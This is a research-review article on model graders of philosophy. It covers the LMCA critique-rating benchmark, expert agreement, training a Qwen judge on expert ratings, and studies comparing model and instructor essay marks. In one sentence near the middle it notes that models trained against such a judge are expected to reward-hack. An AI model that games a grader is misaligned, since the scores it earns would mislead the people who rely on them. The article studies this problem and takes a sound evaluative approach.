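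Raters often can't tell whether a weakness belongs under centrality or strength. Suppose a critic says that approval voting, where people vote for as many candidates as they like, is bad because it fails an important criterion. The critic shows that it fails the criterion, but the criterion isn't important. One rater might take the critic's target to be the claim that approval voting is good, and give 0.9 for centrality and 0.1 for strength. Another might take it to be the claim that approval voting meets the criterion, and give 0.1 for centrality and 0.9 for strength. The raters differ by 0.8 on both scores, but they agree that the critique does little damage, and the product is 0.09 either way. The researchers therefore compare only the product of strength and centrality, which estimates how far the critique refutes the whole position.

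To get the overall score, raters start with this product and adjust it for insight, clarity, errors and irrelevant material. Insight and good writing might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6, while a perfect refutation might get only 0.5 if the writing is unclear, rambling and mistaken elsewhere. This combines analytic and holistic scoring, because raters have to consider each part but don't have to accept the formula's total.

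The rubric also has rules for cases where graders would otherwise go separate ways:

- A generic complaint, such as that a position fails to justify its claims, usually gets 0 for strength.
- An appeal to authority adds nothing to strength. "Most philosophers reject dualism" gets 0 as a reply to an argument for dualism.
- A point gets little or no credit if it is "priced in", meaning that anyone who would write the position must already know it. If someone recommends a policy for one advantage, it is no use replying that policies can have downsides.
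- If a position is ambiguous, raters mainly use the plausible reading on which the critique does worst.

The rule about ambiguity requires some charity from critics. Under this rule, a critic of Pryor's abortion argument would score low for saying only that a fetus can't reason and so isn't a person, because that objection works on only one of the two meanings of "person". A critic who points out that the argument needs both meanings would score much higher.

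Instructors might also want to change the rule that adding bad arguments to a good one usually doesn't lower a critique's strength score, even if 90% of the critique is wrong. The rule makes sense for measuring how much damage a critique does. But a student who lists ten objections in the hope that one works should probably lose marks, and under this rubric those marks have to come off the correctness and overall scores.

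### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position in LMCA claims to bridge the gap between "is" and "ought". Many philosophers think that purely descriptive premises can't entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. The position offers this argument as a counterexample:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

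One critique grants that the argument is valid but objects that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Another objects that the "ought" is in premise 2. The argument works only if premise 2 means, among other things, that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes we ought to do something, we ought to do it. Three experts rated both critiques, and Claude Opus 4 rated the one about premise 1.

| Score | Premise 1 critique, experts | Premise 1 critique, Claude Opus 4 | Premise 2 critique, experts |
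|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 0.9 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.20, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.0 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.90, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Dead weight | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| Single issue | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 |

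The experts are right about premise 1. If Aunt Dahlia believed there was a ghost in the attic, someone who doesn't believe in ghosts could still agree that she believed it. In the same way, someone who thinks nobody has any moral obligations can accept premise 1, because even though it contains the word "ought", it is only about what she thinks, not about what anyone ought to do.

Opus 4 came close to this point. Its written reasoning described premise 1 as a statement about a belief and as "grammatically descriptive". It then concluded that the premise "smuggles in normative content", a well-known fallacy by its account, because the belief is about an obligation. The reasoning did not address whether a person could accept the premise and reject every "ought". Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion after little reasoning.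 They found that showing a model a few rated examples made it reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes.

The model matched the experts exactly on centrality, clarity, dead weight and single issue. It was wrong only on the scores that depend on whether the objection works. If a rubric simply averaged the six specific scores, counting the absence of dead weight as a merit, Cooper's own ratings would give the premise 1 critique 4 out of 6, or 0.67, although she considered it worthless. Multiplying strength by centrality avoids this, because a clear and relevant objection that fails still gets 0.

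The perfect scores for the premise 2 critique may be slightly too high. A defender of the argument could reply that premise 2 doesn't commit anyone to an obligation until we learn what Aunt Dahlia believes. But the critique focuses on the right premise, and any sensible grader should rate it far above the other critique.

### How closely the experts agreed

The researchers measured disagreement with a weighted loss, based on the gaps between two graders' scores for the same critique:

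loss = 0.5 × overall gap + 0.2 × gap in strength × centrality + 0.1 × correctness gap + 0.1 × clarity gap + 0.05 × dead weight gap + 0.05 × single issue gap

If the human rater scores clarity below 0.5, only the overall and clarity gaps count, with equal weight, because scores for an incomprehensible critique mean little. A loss of 0 means perfect agreement. On the premise 1 critique, Opus 4's loss against Cooper's ratings is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73.

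Three colleagues each rated more than a hundred critiques that Cooper had also rated. Each colleague's ratings were closer to her first ratings than those of GPT-5, the best model in the paper.

| Second expert | Shared critiques | Expert's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

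GPT-5 did clearly worse than Oesterheld, with a loss about 1.5 times his. But Cooper and colleagues concluded that the top models were starting to get close to expert performance.

They also ran a more careful test on 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four experts rated every critique and two others rated some, without seeing each other's scores. The experts then discussed their disagreements in writing and in two meetings totaling seven to eight hours. They were told to change a rating only because of the arguments, not because others disagreed. Each expert's loss, measured against the final average, ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's loss was 0.169. The comparison favors the experts somewhat, because the final average includes their own ratings and GPT-5 did not have access to the discussion.

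Cooper also reread most of these critiques before the meetings. Rechecking her ratings reduced their loss against the final average from 0.123 to 0.077, or by more than a third. She had model graders' verdicts available, but felt that they helped much less than rereading did. An instructor with no colleague to consult could try rereading, at least for essays near a grade boundary.

### What the raters disagreed about

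After the discussion, most of the large disagreements had shrunk to 0.3 or less between any two raters, but three stayed larger. A difference of 0.3 is still a lot on a scale from 0 to 1.

One disagreement was about what a text meant, and each side still found the other's reading implausible. Another was about a critique of the position that lacking money doesn't make anyone less free, because only interference by other people can do that. The critique is that it would be odd to call someone unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, and the other three raters gave it 0.70 to 0.78. They couldn't settle how compelling the example was. I think few rubrics could settle this, because the critique's force depends entirely on the reader's intuition.

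The last was about a proposal that the state should make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by relocating households and paying compensation. The critique is that people have a right to choose where they live. Overall ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. Someone who proposes relocating households presumably knows that it overrides their choices, so the proposal could already take the objection into account. But the proposal never mentions the right, which could also be a serious omission.

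Most of the other disagreements also began with differences in interpretation. This was especially common with vague critiques by language models. These sometimes make a correct point, but the next sentence shows a misunderstanding of it, so raters had to decide how much credit the first sentence deserved. Raters also differed over how much detail a critique needs to count as a refutation.

The team also had trouble deciding how much background knowledge to use when rating. One critique targets the position that choosing a deaf embryo during fertility treatment is morally similar to deafening a newborn. It relies on a person-affecting view, on which an act is wrong only if it makes someone worse off, and the deaf child would otherwise never have existed. Many people find that view attractive at first, but philosophers have raised serious objections to it. The critique should score fairly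 high if a rater ignores those objections and lower if the rater considers them. The team aimed for something in between but didn't always agree on where. Instructors could avoid some of this disagreement by deciding in advance which literature a student should know, since the same paragraph might deserve more credit in a first-year course than in a graduate seminar.

The experts also found it hard to give exact ratings in the middle of the scale. They could usually explain why a critique deserved 0.01 rather than 0.1 for strength. But when two ratings between about 0.2 and 0.8 differed by less than 0.3, they sometimes found no concrete reason for the difference. This is a problem for grading essays, because most students' work falls in the middle of the scale.

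### One main rater and many weak critiques

In the 2026 version, Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques, and more than half have no second rater. A model's LMCA score therefore mostly measures how well it agrees with her. The other raters are a small group who work on similar questions and spent hours discussing their standards. Philosophers from other departments might agree with them less, but nobody can tell how much less until some rate the same texts.

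The critiques also come from an unusual mix of sources. Language models wrote 478 of the paper's 951 critiques, and these are disproportionately weak, while the long critiques the researchers wrote are almost always strong. A grader could therefore do quite well by recognizing who wrote a critique, without following its argument. The raters couldn't see the source either, but they could often guess it.

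Other choices made the test harder for models. The team generated many critiques and kept some that its best model graders disagreed on and some that those graders rated highly, rightly or wrongly. Models might do better on critiques not selected this way. It is hard to say whether this added difficulty outweighs the help models could get from style.

### The newest scores and the agreement ceiling

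The paper ranked models by how well they ordered critiques of the same position. If a model scores the worse of two critiques higher, its error is the gap between the expert's overall scores, so ranking a 0.43 above a 0.45 gives an error of 0.02. If the model scores them equally, its error is half the gap. Random guessing had an average error of 0.173. GPT-5 had the lowest, at 0.080, followed by o3-pro at 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.090. GPT-4.1 nano did no better than guessing.

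Turning on the models' "thinking" modes made little difference. It reduced Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train these modes mainly on mathematics and programming, and that the skills learned there don't carry over to philosophy. The standard prompt already asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the result doesn't show that reasoning is useless.

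According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, LMCA's score is now the Pearson correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. This is easier to understand than the older losses, but like any correlation, it doesn't measure whether a model's ratings are too high overall. The score also compares critiques of different positions, so a model could score higher by recognizing the style of weak critiques, even if it couldn't rank two critiques of the same text.

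The agreement ceiling is about 85, because even an ideal grader can't predict the noise in the experts' ratings. If experts' errors are random, independent and equally large, a ceiling of 85 (a correlation of 0.85) implies that two experts' ratings would correlate at about 0.85², or 0.72. A model that scored 75 would then match an expert's ratings slightly better than a second expert would, but still fall short of the ceiling. The estimate doesn't account for mistakes that the raters share, so a model that avoided one would lose points even though it was right.

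LMCA is easy to confuse with the Conceptual Reasoning Index, a composite score of which it makes up 60%. Another 20% comes from ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't consider "A and B" more probable than A alone. The remaining 20% comes from DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory. LMCA, ACCoRD and DTBench have ceilings of 85, 100 and 100, so the ceiling for the index is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

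In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6. The index combines a model's score for judging arguments (LMCA) with two other tests, which contribute at most 40 points, so Claude Opus 5's LMCA score must have been at least about 56. Cooper and colleagues report that the best LMCA score was well below 85, and they loosely expected models to start reaching the ceiling about a year later. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, so models released since August may already be closer.

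*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports a small evaluation of a recent model, Claude Opus 4.8, using the older ranking error. The model's error was 0.065 when it answered immediately and 0.050 when it reasoned first. The error with reasoning is well below GPT-5's 0.080, although the two evaluations may not have used the same critiques.

### Training a model on the ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* mainly tested whether expert ratings could turn a weaker model into a better grader. The researchers had Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight model, answer with a single digit from 0 to 9 and no written reasoning. They then averaged the possible digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. This method produces the same rating every time, and experts don't have to write example explanations for the training data, which would take much longer than rating.

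Training moved the model's probabilities toward a bell curve around the expert's rating, r, on the digit scale. The target probability of digit k is proportional to

exp(−(k − r)² / 2σ²)

where σ sets the width of the curve. If the expert's rating corresponds to a 6, the model gets most credit for probability on 6, some for 5 and 7, and almost none for 1. Training only on the average would have let the model express a middling rating by splitting its probability between the lowest and highest digits.

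The researchers divided the data into training and test sets in five different ways. After three passes through the training data, the model improved on the test critiques every time. It closed about half the gap to Opus 4.8 and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. On one of the five divisions, they also trained for longer:

| Ranking error on test critiques | Untrained | Three passes | Twelve passes |
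|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
| Mandarin translation | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

The longer training more than halved the error in English, using only 262 rated critiques. An expert could rate that many in about 44 hours, at ten minutes each. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a specialized grader, though the twelve-pass result comes from a single split of the data.

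Most of the improvement was on bad critiques. One test set had 100 critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, 58 written by language models and 42 by people. The untrained model gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written critiques and 10% of the human-written ones. After training, it gave none of the 100 such a high score. The difference between 29% and 10% is probably not due to chance, but the untrained model rated both groups far too high, with averages of 0.72 for the model-written critiques and 0.62 for the human-written ones.

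The model may have mistaken fluent, confident prose for good argument. Another explanation is that the team used model graders to choose which model-written critiques to include, so LMCA contains more critiques that fool such graders. The researchers consider this selection fairly weak, since nobody chose critiques to fool Qwen in particular.

To check whether training had only taught the model to recognize a style, the researchers tested it on rewritten critiques. It kept its advantage over the untrained model, and both models rated the rewritten critiques nearly the same as the originals, so the gains don't depend on exact wording. Results on the translations were less consistent. After three passes of training, the trained model did worse than the untrained one in Mandarin on two of the five divisions, although longer training may fix this.

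Neither test proves that the model's scores depend on the reasoning in a critique. A generic complaint is still generic after a rewrite or a translation, so the model could pass both tests by having learned to give generic complaints low scores. That would be useful, but it wouldn't help with the Aunt Dahlia critique, which is specific, clear and wrong. A stricter test would use pairs of critiques that differ only in the step that makes one of them fail. This test would matter most if developers trained other models to get high scores from this one, since the researchers expect reward hacking to be a major challenge in that kind of training.

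## Checking model graders against instructors on whole essays

The best language models are getting close to experts at judging single critiques, but the evidence is less encouraging for whole essays, which instructors have to mark. In recent studies, models usually gave an essay nearly the same mark each time, and some ranked essays in roughly the right order. But they marked the best work too low and the weakest too high, and their agreement with instructors varied a lot between universities. None of the large studies used philosophy essays, so a philosophy department that wants a model grader will have to test one on its own students' work.

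### How to run the test

A department could run the test like this:

1. Collect 100 or more past essays, with the students' permission, including enough excellent and very weak ones to see how the model treats them.
2. Remove names and old marks, and have two instructors mark every essay without seeing each other's marks or the model's.
3. Use some of the essays to choose a model and a prompt, then leave both unchanged.
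4. Have the model mark each remaining essay several times, always in a new chat.
5. Compare the model with each instructor, and the instructors with each other, on correlation, weighted kappa, average mark and spread.

Testing a model on more essays gives a more precise estimate of how closely its marks track an instructor's. If the two sets of marks correlate at 0.60 on 50 essays, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.75. With 150 essays, the range narrows to 0.49 to 0.69.

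Very good and very bad essays are easy to tell apart, so including many of them raises the correlation between the model's grades and the instructors', and the model will look better in the test than it would on an ordinary class. The two instructors' agreement with each other rises for the same reason, so it is still fair to compare the model with them.

Comparing the model with the average of the two instructors is less fair. Suppose the instructors' marks correlate at 0.50, and the model's marks correlate at 0.50 with each of theirs. The model then matches each instructor as well as the other instructor does. But its correlation with their average would be 0.58, because averaging removes some of the noise in their marks. A careless writer could then claim that the model agrees with the instructors better than they agree with each other.

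Researchers often have only one instructor mark each essay. This was true of the two largest studies of university work below, so the researchers had to take their figures for human agreement from other people's research or go without them.

### Psychology assignments at three universities

Two separate British studies of university marking, by different teams, made the news in 2026. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* reported that models matched the human degree class only about half the time. In August, Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reported that models typically give higher marks than people. The first study used psychology assignments and the second used bioscience essays, so neither covered philosophy or any other humanities subject. The models in the psychology study gave slightly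 lower marks than people on average, unlike those in the bioscience study.

The full psychology results are in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 assignments from Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan University. The researchers used a fifth of the assignments to choose a prompt for each model and tested the models on the other 608.

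| | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments in the test | 106 | 138 | 364 |
| Highest rank correlation with human marks | 0.67 (GPT-5.4) | 0.46 (Claude) | 0.43 (Claude) |
| Highest weighted kappa | 0.61 (GPT-5.4) | 0.41 (Claude) | 0.33 (Claude) |
| Most matches on degree class | 62% (Gemini) | 57% (Gemini) | 37% (Claude) |
| Smallest typical error, in marks | 7.3 (GPT-5.4) | 6.7 (Gemini) | 10.6 (Claude) |
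| Typical error from giving everyone the average mark | 9.0 | 7.0 | 11.2 |

The typical error here is the root-mean-square error, which counts large errors more heavily than small ones. The last row is the standard deviation of the human marks, which is the error a marker would make by giving every assignment the average mark.

In a 1997 study of psychology marking, pairs of human markers correlated at between 0.47 and 0.93 on compulsory units. GPT-5.4's correlation of 0.67 at Cambridge falls within that range, and the best models at the other two universities fell just below it. But a range this wide is an undemanding standard, and nobody measured how closely the markers of these assignments would have agreed with each other.

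The best model matched the degree class only modestly more often than a marker who gave every assignment an upper second without reading it. At Cambridge, where 53% of the test assignments had upper-second marks, that marker would have been right 53% of the time and the best model was right 62% of the time. At Manchester Met, the figures were 36% and 37%.

At Nottingham, Claude and GPT-5.4 both had a typical error of 7.6 marks, which is worse than giving every assignment the average mark of 63. This was partly because both models marked about three or four points too low overall. Their marks still contained some information about which assignments were better.

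#### Marks pulled toward the middle

All three models compressed the scale at all three universities. Where human marks differed by 10 points, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 on average. The models' average mark was about 12 points below the human mark for firsts and about 12 above it for work marked below 50. The models were most accurate on assignments that people had marked 60 to 64.

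Some of this apparent compression comes from the human marks. An instructor who gives an essay 80 has probably been a little generous, since unusually high marks are partly luck. Suppose two equally strict instructors' marks correlate at 0.7 and the class average is 65. If the first instructor gives a group of essays 80, the second will give the same essays about 75.5 on average, and so would a perfect marker. A model that gave them 68 would seem 12 marks too harsh, but it would actually be only 7.5 marks too harsh.

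This can't explain most of the compression in the psychology study. Even if the human markers had correlated at only 0.47, a perfect marker would have shrunk a 10-point difference to 4.7 points, still much more than 3. But a second instructor is useful because a department can group essays by the first instructor's mark, compare the marks the second instructor and the model gave each group, and count against the model only the shrinkage beyond the second instructor's.

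Compressed marks are hard to correct afterwards. Adding 3.9 to every mark Claude gave raised its weighted kappa from 0.39 to 0.46 and cut its average error from 7.4 marks to 6.7. Stretching its marks to match the human spread raised kappa further, to 0.49, but the average error rose to 7.6 because stretching also enlarges every mistake. A department would have to decide whether awarding enough firsts matters more than being close on the typical essay.

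Averaging the three models' marks was not detectably better than using the best single model at any university, though it spares a department from guessing which model will be best. The models tended to make the same mistakes, so a second model is a poor substitute for a second instructor. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with about 19% if their errors had been independent. Some of these shared errors may be the human marker's, since three models that rightly disagreed with a harsh mark would all count as too generous, but nobody can tell without a second human mark.

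#### Prompts and rubrics

The researchers tried 27 prompts with each model. The prompts varied in how much of the rubric they included, whether they gave the usual distribution of grades, and whether they asked for a mark directly, a score on each criterion, or a degree class first.

Giving the models the university's full rubric helped none of them and increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 marks. This fits with the finding that many lecturers don't mark from the written criteria themselves. Telling the models the usual grade distribution reduced Claude's and Gemini's average errors by about half a mark. A further instruction to stop bunching marks in the middle improved none of the models and made Claude slightly worse.

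The best prompt differed for each model, and the best prompts at one university were often poor at another. These differences may be mostly noise, because the researchers had only 27 complete assignments from Cambridge on which to compare 27 prompts. An instructor who tries dozens of prompts on 20 essays will almost certainly find one that looks excellent, but it will probably do worse on the next class. It would be better to try two or three prompts that differ in some important way.

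The models' average error was 3.1 marks larger at Manchester Met than at Cambridge, but Manchester Met's wider range of grades accounts for only 0.4 of those marks. The models were less accurate there even on work of the same standard. The assignments may have been harder to judge, or the human markers may have agreed less with one another. In either case, a model's good result at Cambridge is weak evidence of how it would do elsewhere, even in the same subject.

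### Bioscience essays and the effect of one long chat

The August headline was based on *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words. They chose the essays from a pool of 450 to cover the range of marks, but found few essays with marks below 50 or above 80. The models scored each essay on seven criteria, and the researchers combined the scores using the course's weights.

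The human average was 66.1. How far the models departed from it depended heavily on how the researchers used them:

| What the model had | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric only, separate chats | +1.2 | −3.6 |
| Rubric only, essays one after another in the same chat | +7.1 | +7.3 |
| Rubric and human marks | +2 to +4 | +2 to +4 |
| Rubric, human marks and feedback | +5.2 | +2 to +4 |

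The models marked higher than humans in most of these conditions, but not all. Marking the essays in one long chat seems to add about 6 marks for GPT-4o and 11 for GPT-5.1 Instant. Kay and colleagues couldn't explain this, and they didn't check whether the marks rose from the first essay to the last. This is a serious problem for anyone who grades many essays in the same chat, but they can easily avoid it by starting a new one for each essay.

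The language models compressed the range of marks even more than in psychology. According to the researchers' statistical model, an essay that a person marked 50 would get about 66 from a language model, and one marked 80 would get about 67. Kay and colleagues say that the models may broadly recognize better and weaker essays, which seems generous when a gap of 30 marks shrinks to about one. Both GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant are now well behind the best models. Only one academic marked each essay, so some of the disagreement between human and model marks is again due to noise in the human marks.

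GPT-4o and the academics also disagreed more about the parts of an essay than about its overall mark. In its worst condition, GPT-4o scored essays 16 marks higher than the academics did on content. On organization, its marks for single essays ranged from 37 below the academics' to 40 above. These errors partly cancelled out in the total, so a reasonable total doesn't mean that the parts are right. A department that wants to give separate scores for argument and clarity should test each score.

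### Short essays and small mistakes

In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini and three generations of Llama, Meta's open-weight model family, on three sets of essays. Two sets contained 3,352 school essays in total, and the third contained 1,917 essays by undergraduates learning English. At least for the two school sets, the researchers could compare their results with the agreement between human raters.

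On the school essays, two human raters had a weighted kappa of 0.72, while no model got above 0.30 with either of them. On the undergraduates' essays, the best model reached 0.34. The models ranked essays better than these figures suggest. Llama 3, for example, had a kappa of about 0.30 on one set of school essays but a correlation of 0.57, so it disagreed with the raters partly because it used the scale differently.

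Newer models weren't consistently better in this study, but that doesn't mean progress has stopped, because GPT-5 mini is a small model and none of the six was among the best available when the paper appeared. Rangel and Davalos later got a kappa of 0.60 on a different collection of school essays with the best open-weight model they tried.

Mathew and colleagues also read essays on which people and models disagreed most. The models tended to overrate short or underdeveloped essays that addressed the question. They also tended to underrate well-developed essays with small spelling or punctuation mistakes, which the human raters mostly forgave.

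This would matter a lot in philosophy. Suppose the question is whether it is ever right to break a promise, and a student writes:

> It is sometimes right to break a promise. If I promise to meet a friend for lunch and see someone drowning on the way, I should save them. So promises are not absolute.

This answers the question, and the example is good. But most instructors would want much more from an essay, such as what the case shows about promises in general, or whether the friend would have released the student from the promise anyway. A grader who mainly checks for a thesis and a reason might give it a decent mark.

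It isn't clear that the models overrate short essays because of their length, though. In these collections, short essays mostly have low human scores, and a model that compresses the scale will overrate anything with a low score. Separating the two explanations would require comparing short and long essays with the same human score. If the model overrates both equally, the problem is compression. Mathew and colleagues based their account partly on reading examples, and they say existing data can't test their idea that people forgive small errors when the argument is well developed.

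### Older and smaller studies

*Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues, 2025) reports the most negative result. Five models each scored 67 Italian psychology essays three times: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Small 3.1 and DeepSeek Prover v2. Their agreement with the human marks was no better than chance, with weighted kappa between −0.04 and 0.02.

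This is weaker evidence against model graders than it seems. The essays were proposals for projects to improve well-being, and instructors gave nearly all of them high marks, with an average of 26.3 out of 30 and at least half between 25 and 28. Differences that small may be mostly noise, so two instructors might not have agreed on the ranking either. The researchers couldn't check, because nobody had recorded which of the two instructors gave which mark.

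Still, the models' marks were hardly usable. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 gave every essay full marks for relevance to the topic. DeepSeek's average total was only about half a mark above the human average, but its marks had almost no correlation with the human marks (0.02).

*Grading the Graders* (Wetzler, Cassidy and colleagues, 2024) compared ChatGPT 3.5 and 4o with eight instructors on 186 essays from an introductory psychology course at West Point, the US military academy. On average, ChatGPT 3.5 gave higher marks than the instructors, while 4o came closer to their marks. Both versions compressed the scale, a problem that persists in the much more capable models of early 2026.

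In *Large Language Models in Student Assessment* (2024), Lundgren had GPT-4 grade 60 master's essays in political science, a subject closer to philosophy than those in most of this research. GPT-4's average grade was close to the human average, but agreement on individual essays was low and GPT-4's grades covered a narrower range. Lundgren tried four sets of grading instructions and found little difference between them, which suggested to him that GPT-4 was responding to general features of the writing instead of the criteria. That is plausible, but the result is now mainly of historical interest.

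*Can AI grade your essays?* (2024) had an unusually good human comparison, with 37 teachers, but covered only 20 essays by German pupils in years 7 and 8. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o1 matched the teachers' scores more closely than the open-weight models Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B did, and performed best on criteria about language. The models tended to score too high. They also needed more work on judging content, so few philosophy instructors would find the results reassuring.

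Some early results sounded better because the researchers counted scores within one point of each other as agreement. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, described a study by Tate and colleagues in which ChatGPT was within one point of a human grader on 89% of one batch of essays, scored on a six-point scale. But in the school essays that Rangel and Davalos used, 85% of the human scores were 2, 3 or 4, so giving every essay a 3 would have been within one point 85% of the time. In the Tate study, ChatGPT's figure fell to 76% on a batch of 493 history essays, so results from English classes may not carry over to other subjects.

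Other studies have been more favorable. Gaggioli and colleagues cite a recent review in which most studies found good or excellent agreement between models and people. *AI grades law school exams about as well as human law professors* (2025), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, points to a study with that finding. Law exams often ask students to find the legal issues in a set of facts, so professors can write down most of the right answers in advance, which philosophy instructors usually can't do. But Kay and colleagues cite a study of doctoral theses in which models agreed very poorly with human assessors.

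### When models agree on one reading of a rubric

A study of the Thai bar exam shows why it can be a mistake for an instructor to trust an essay's mark more because several models agree on it. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) gave the same 15 exam answers to three trained examiners and 26 models. All of them had the question, the official rubric and a reference answer.

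Under the rubric, a correct conclusion gets 0 or 1 out of 10 if the reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if the reasoning is good. In three of the answers, the candidate reached the correct conclusion but didn't cite the section of the law that decides the case. The rubric doesn't specify how to treat that omission.

| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
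|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

All three models identified the missing section, as the examiners did, but gave it a different weight than examiner A did. Of the 26 models, 22 gave these answers scores close to those of B and C, and three gave scores in between. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, came close to A's scores, and no model consistently marked as A did.

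The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of graders. Across all 15 answers, alpha was 0.77 for the three models in the table and 0.36 for the examiners. Without the three disputed answers, it was 0.79 for the models and 0.73 for the examiners. The models were much more consistent than the examiners only because the models all treated the omission similarly.

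On the first answer, B and C called the reasoning good, while the three models called it acceptable and gave it about 1.5 to 2 marks less, so the models did not quite take B and C's side. They may have arrived at a third reading, or they may just have been avoiding extreme marks. Either way, the risk is that 26 models agree only because they share a habit. A department that picks the model closest to the average examiner will also pick one that ignores A's view, even if A is right.

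The same thing could easily happen with essays on Pryor's abortion argument. Suppose a student correctly concludes that the argument fails and discusses several objections sensibly, but never notices that "person" has two meanings. One instructor might give the essay a low mark for missing the main problem, while another might give it an upper second for the quality of the discussion. If the rubric doesn't cover the case, several models might all give it 64, but their agreement wouldn't show which instructor was right. The instructors need to settle the question themselves and write the answer into the rubric, which would also help them mark the next essay consistently.

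### Evidence from philosophy and ethics

There seems to be no large published comparison of models' and instructors' marks on whole philosophy essays. The closest is Bao and Early's work on ethical reasoning essays, which used trained raters instead of instructors.

The best-known test with a philosophy teacher is an anecdote about a single essay. The French broadcaster France 3 had ChatGPT write a baccalauréat philosophy essay, then asked a teacher and several chatbots to grade it. The chatbots were much more generous than the teacher. This fits the idea that models overrate weak work, but with one essay and one teacher, we can't tell whether the chatbots could distinguish good essays from bad ones or whether a second teacher would have agreed with the first. Because ChatGPT wrote the essay, the chatbots may also have graded it higher for resembling their own writing. A department could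 run a much better test in an afternoon by adding a few students' essays and a second teacher.

The existing studies can't show whether philosophy essays are harder for models to grade than psychology essays. Philosophy might be harder because the quality of an essay can depend on one step in an argument, or easier if instructors write criteria as specific as the ones for objections and replies described earlier.

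### Feedback on drafts and final marks

The evidence supports using models more for commenting on drafts than for marking. Tech & Learning's *Scientists Compared ChatGPT Writing Assessments to Human Assessments. Here's What They Found* describes a study of feedback on 200 school history essays. Teachers gave better feedback overall, but ChatGPT's was closer in quality than expected and better in some ways. A student who gets no comments from an instructor before the deadline might well benefit from a model's.

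OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment*, an earlier report on the psychology study, found that models wrote three to eight times as much feedback as human markers. When the researchers made the lengths equal, staff and students in focus groups had trouble telling the models' feedback from the markers'. This doesn't show that the models' comments were correct. Claude Opus 4's explanation of why Aunt Dahlia's argument fails read like a philosopher's, but it was wrong. Students should treat such comments as objections to think about, and an instructor could ask them which ones they rejected and why.

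Experts disagree about whether to give students a provisional mark as well. Tate thinks ChatGPT's grades are suitable for low-stakes uses such as a first draft. Kay and colleagues think students would be unwise to judge their own standard by them, and their results suggest they are right. A student whose draft deserves 50 might get 66 from the model, decide that an upper second is good enough, and stop working on it. The students who most need to revise would get the most misleading marks. Instead of a mark, a model could give students a list of the criteria their draft hasn't met yet.

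None of these studies supports using a model alone for final marks. The staff and students whom OPRAISE consulted didn't endorse that either, and some students said they would feel cheated if AI marked their work. Better models may change the evidence, and a department could repeat its own test whenever a new one appears. It should save the double-marked essays for these tests and keep them private, since a model trained on them and their marks would have an unfair advantage.

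Model graders are more promising as a check on the instructor's marks. OPRAISE suggests having a model mark alongside a person and reviewing any essay where their marks differ widely. But if departments compare the raw marks, they will mostly review firsts and fails, because the model's marks are compressed and differ most from an instructor's at the extremes. For example, a 75 from an instructor and a 64 from a model may not reflect a real disagreement.

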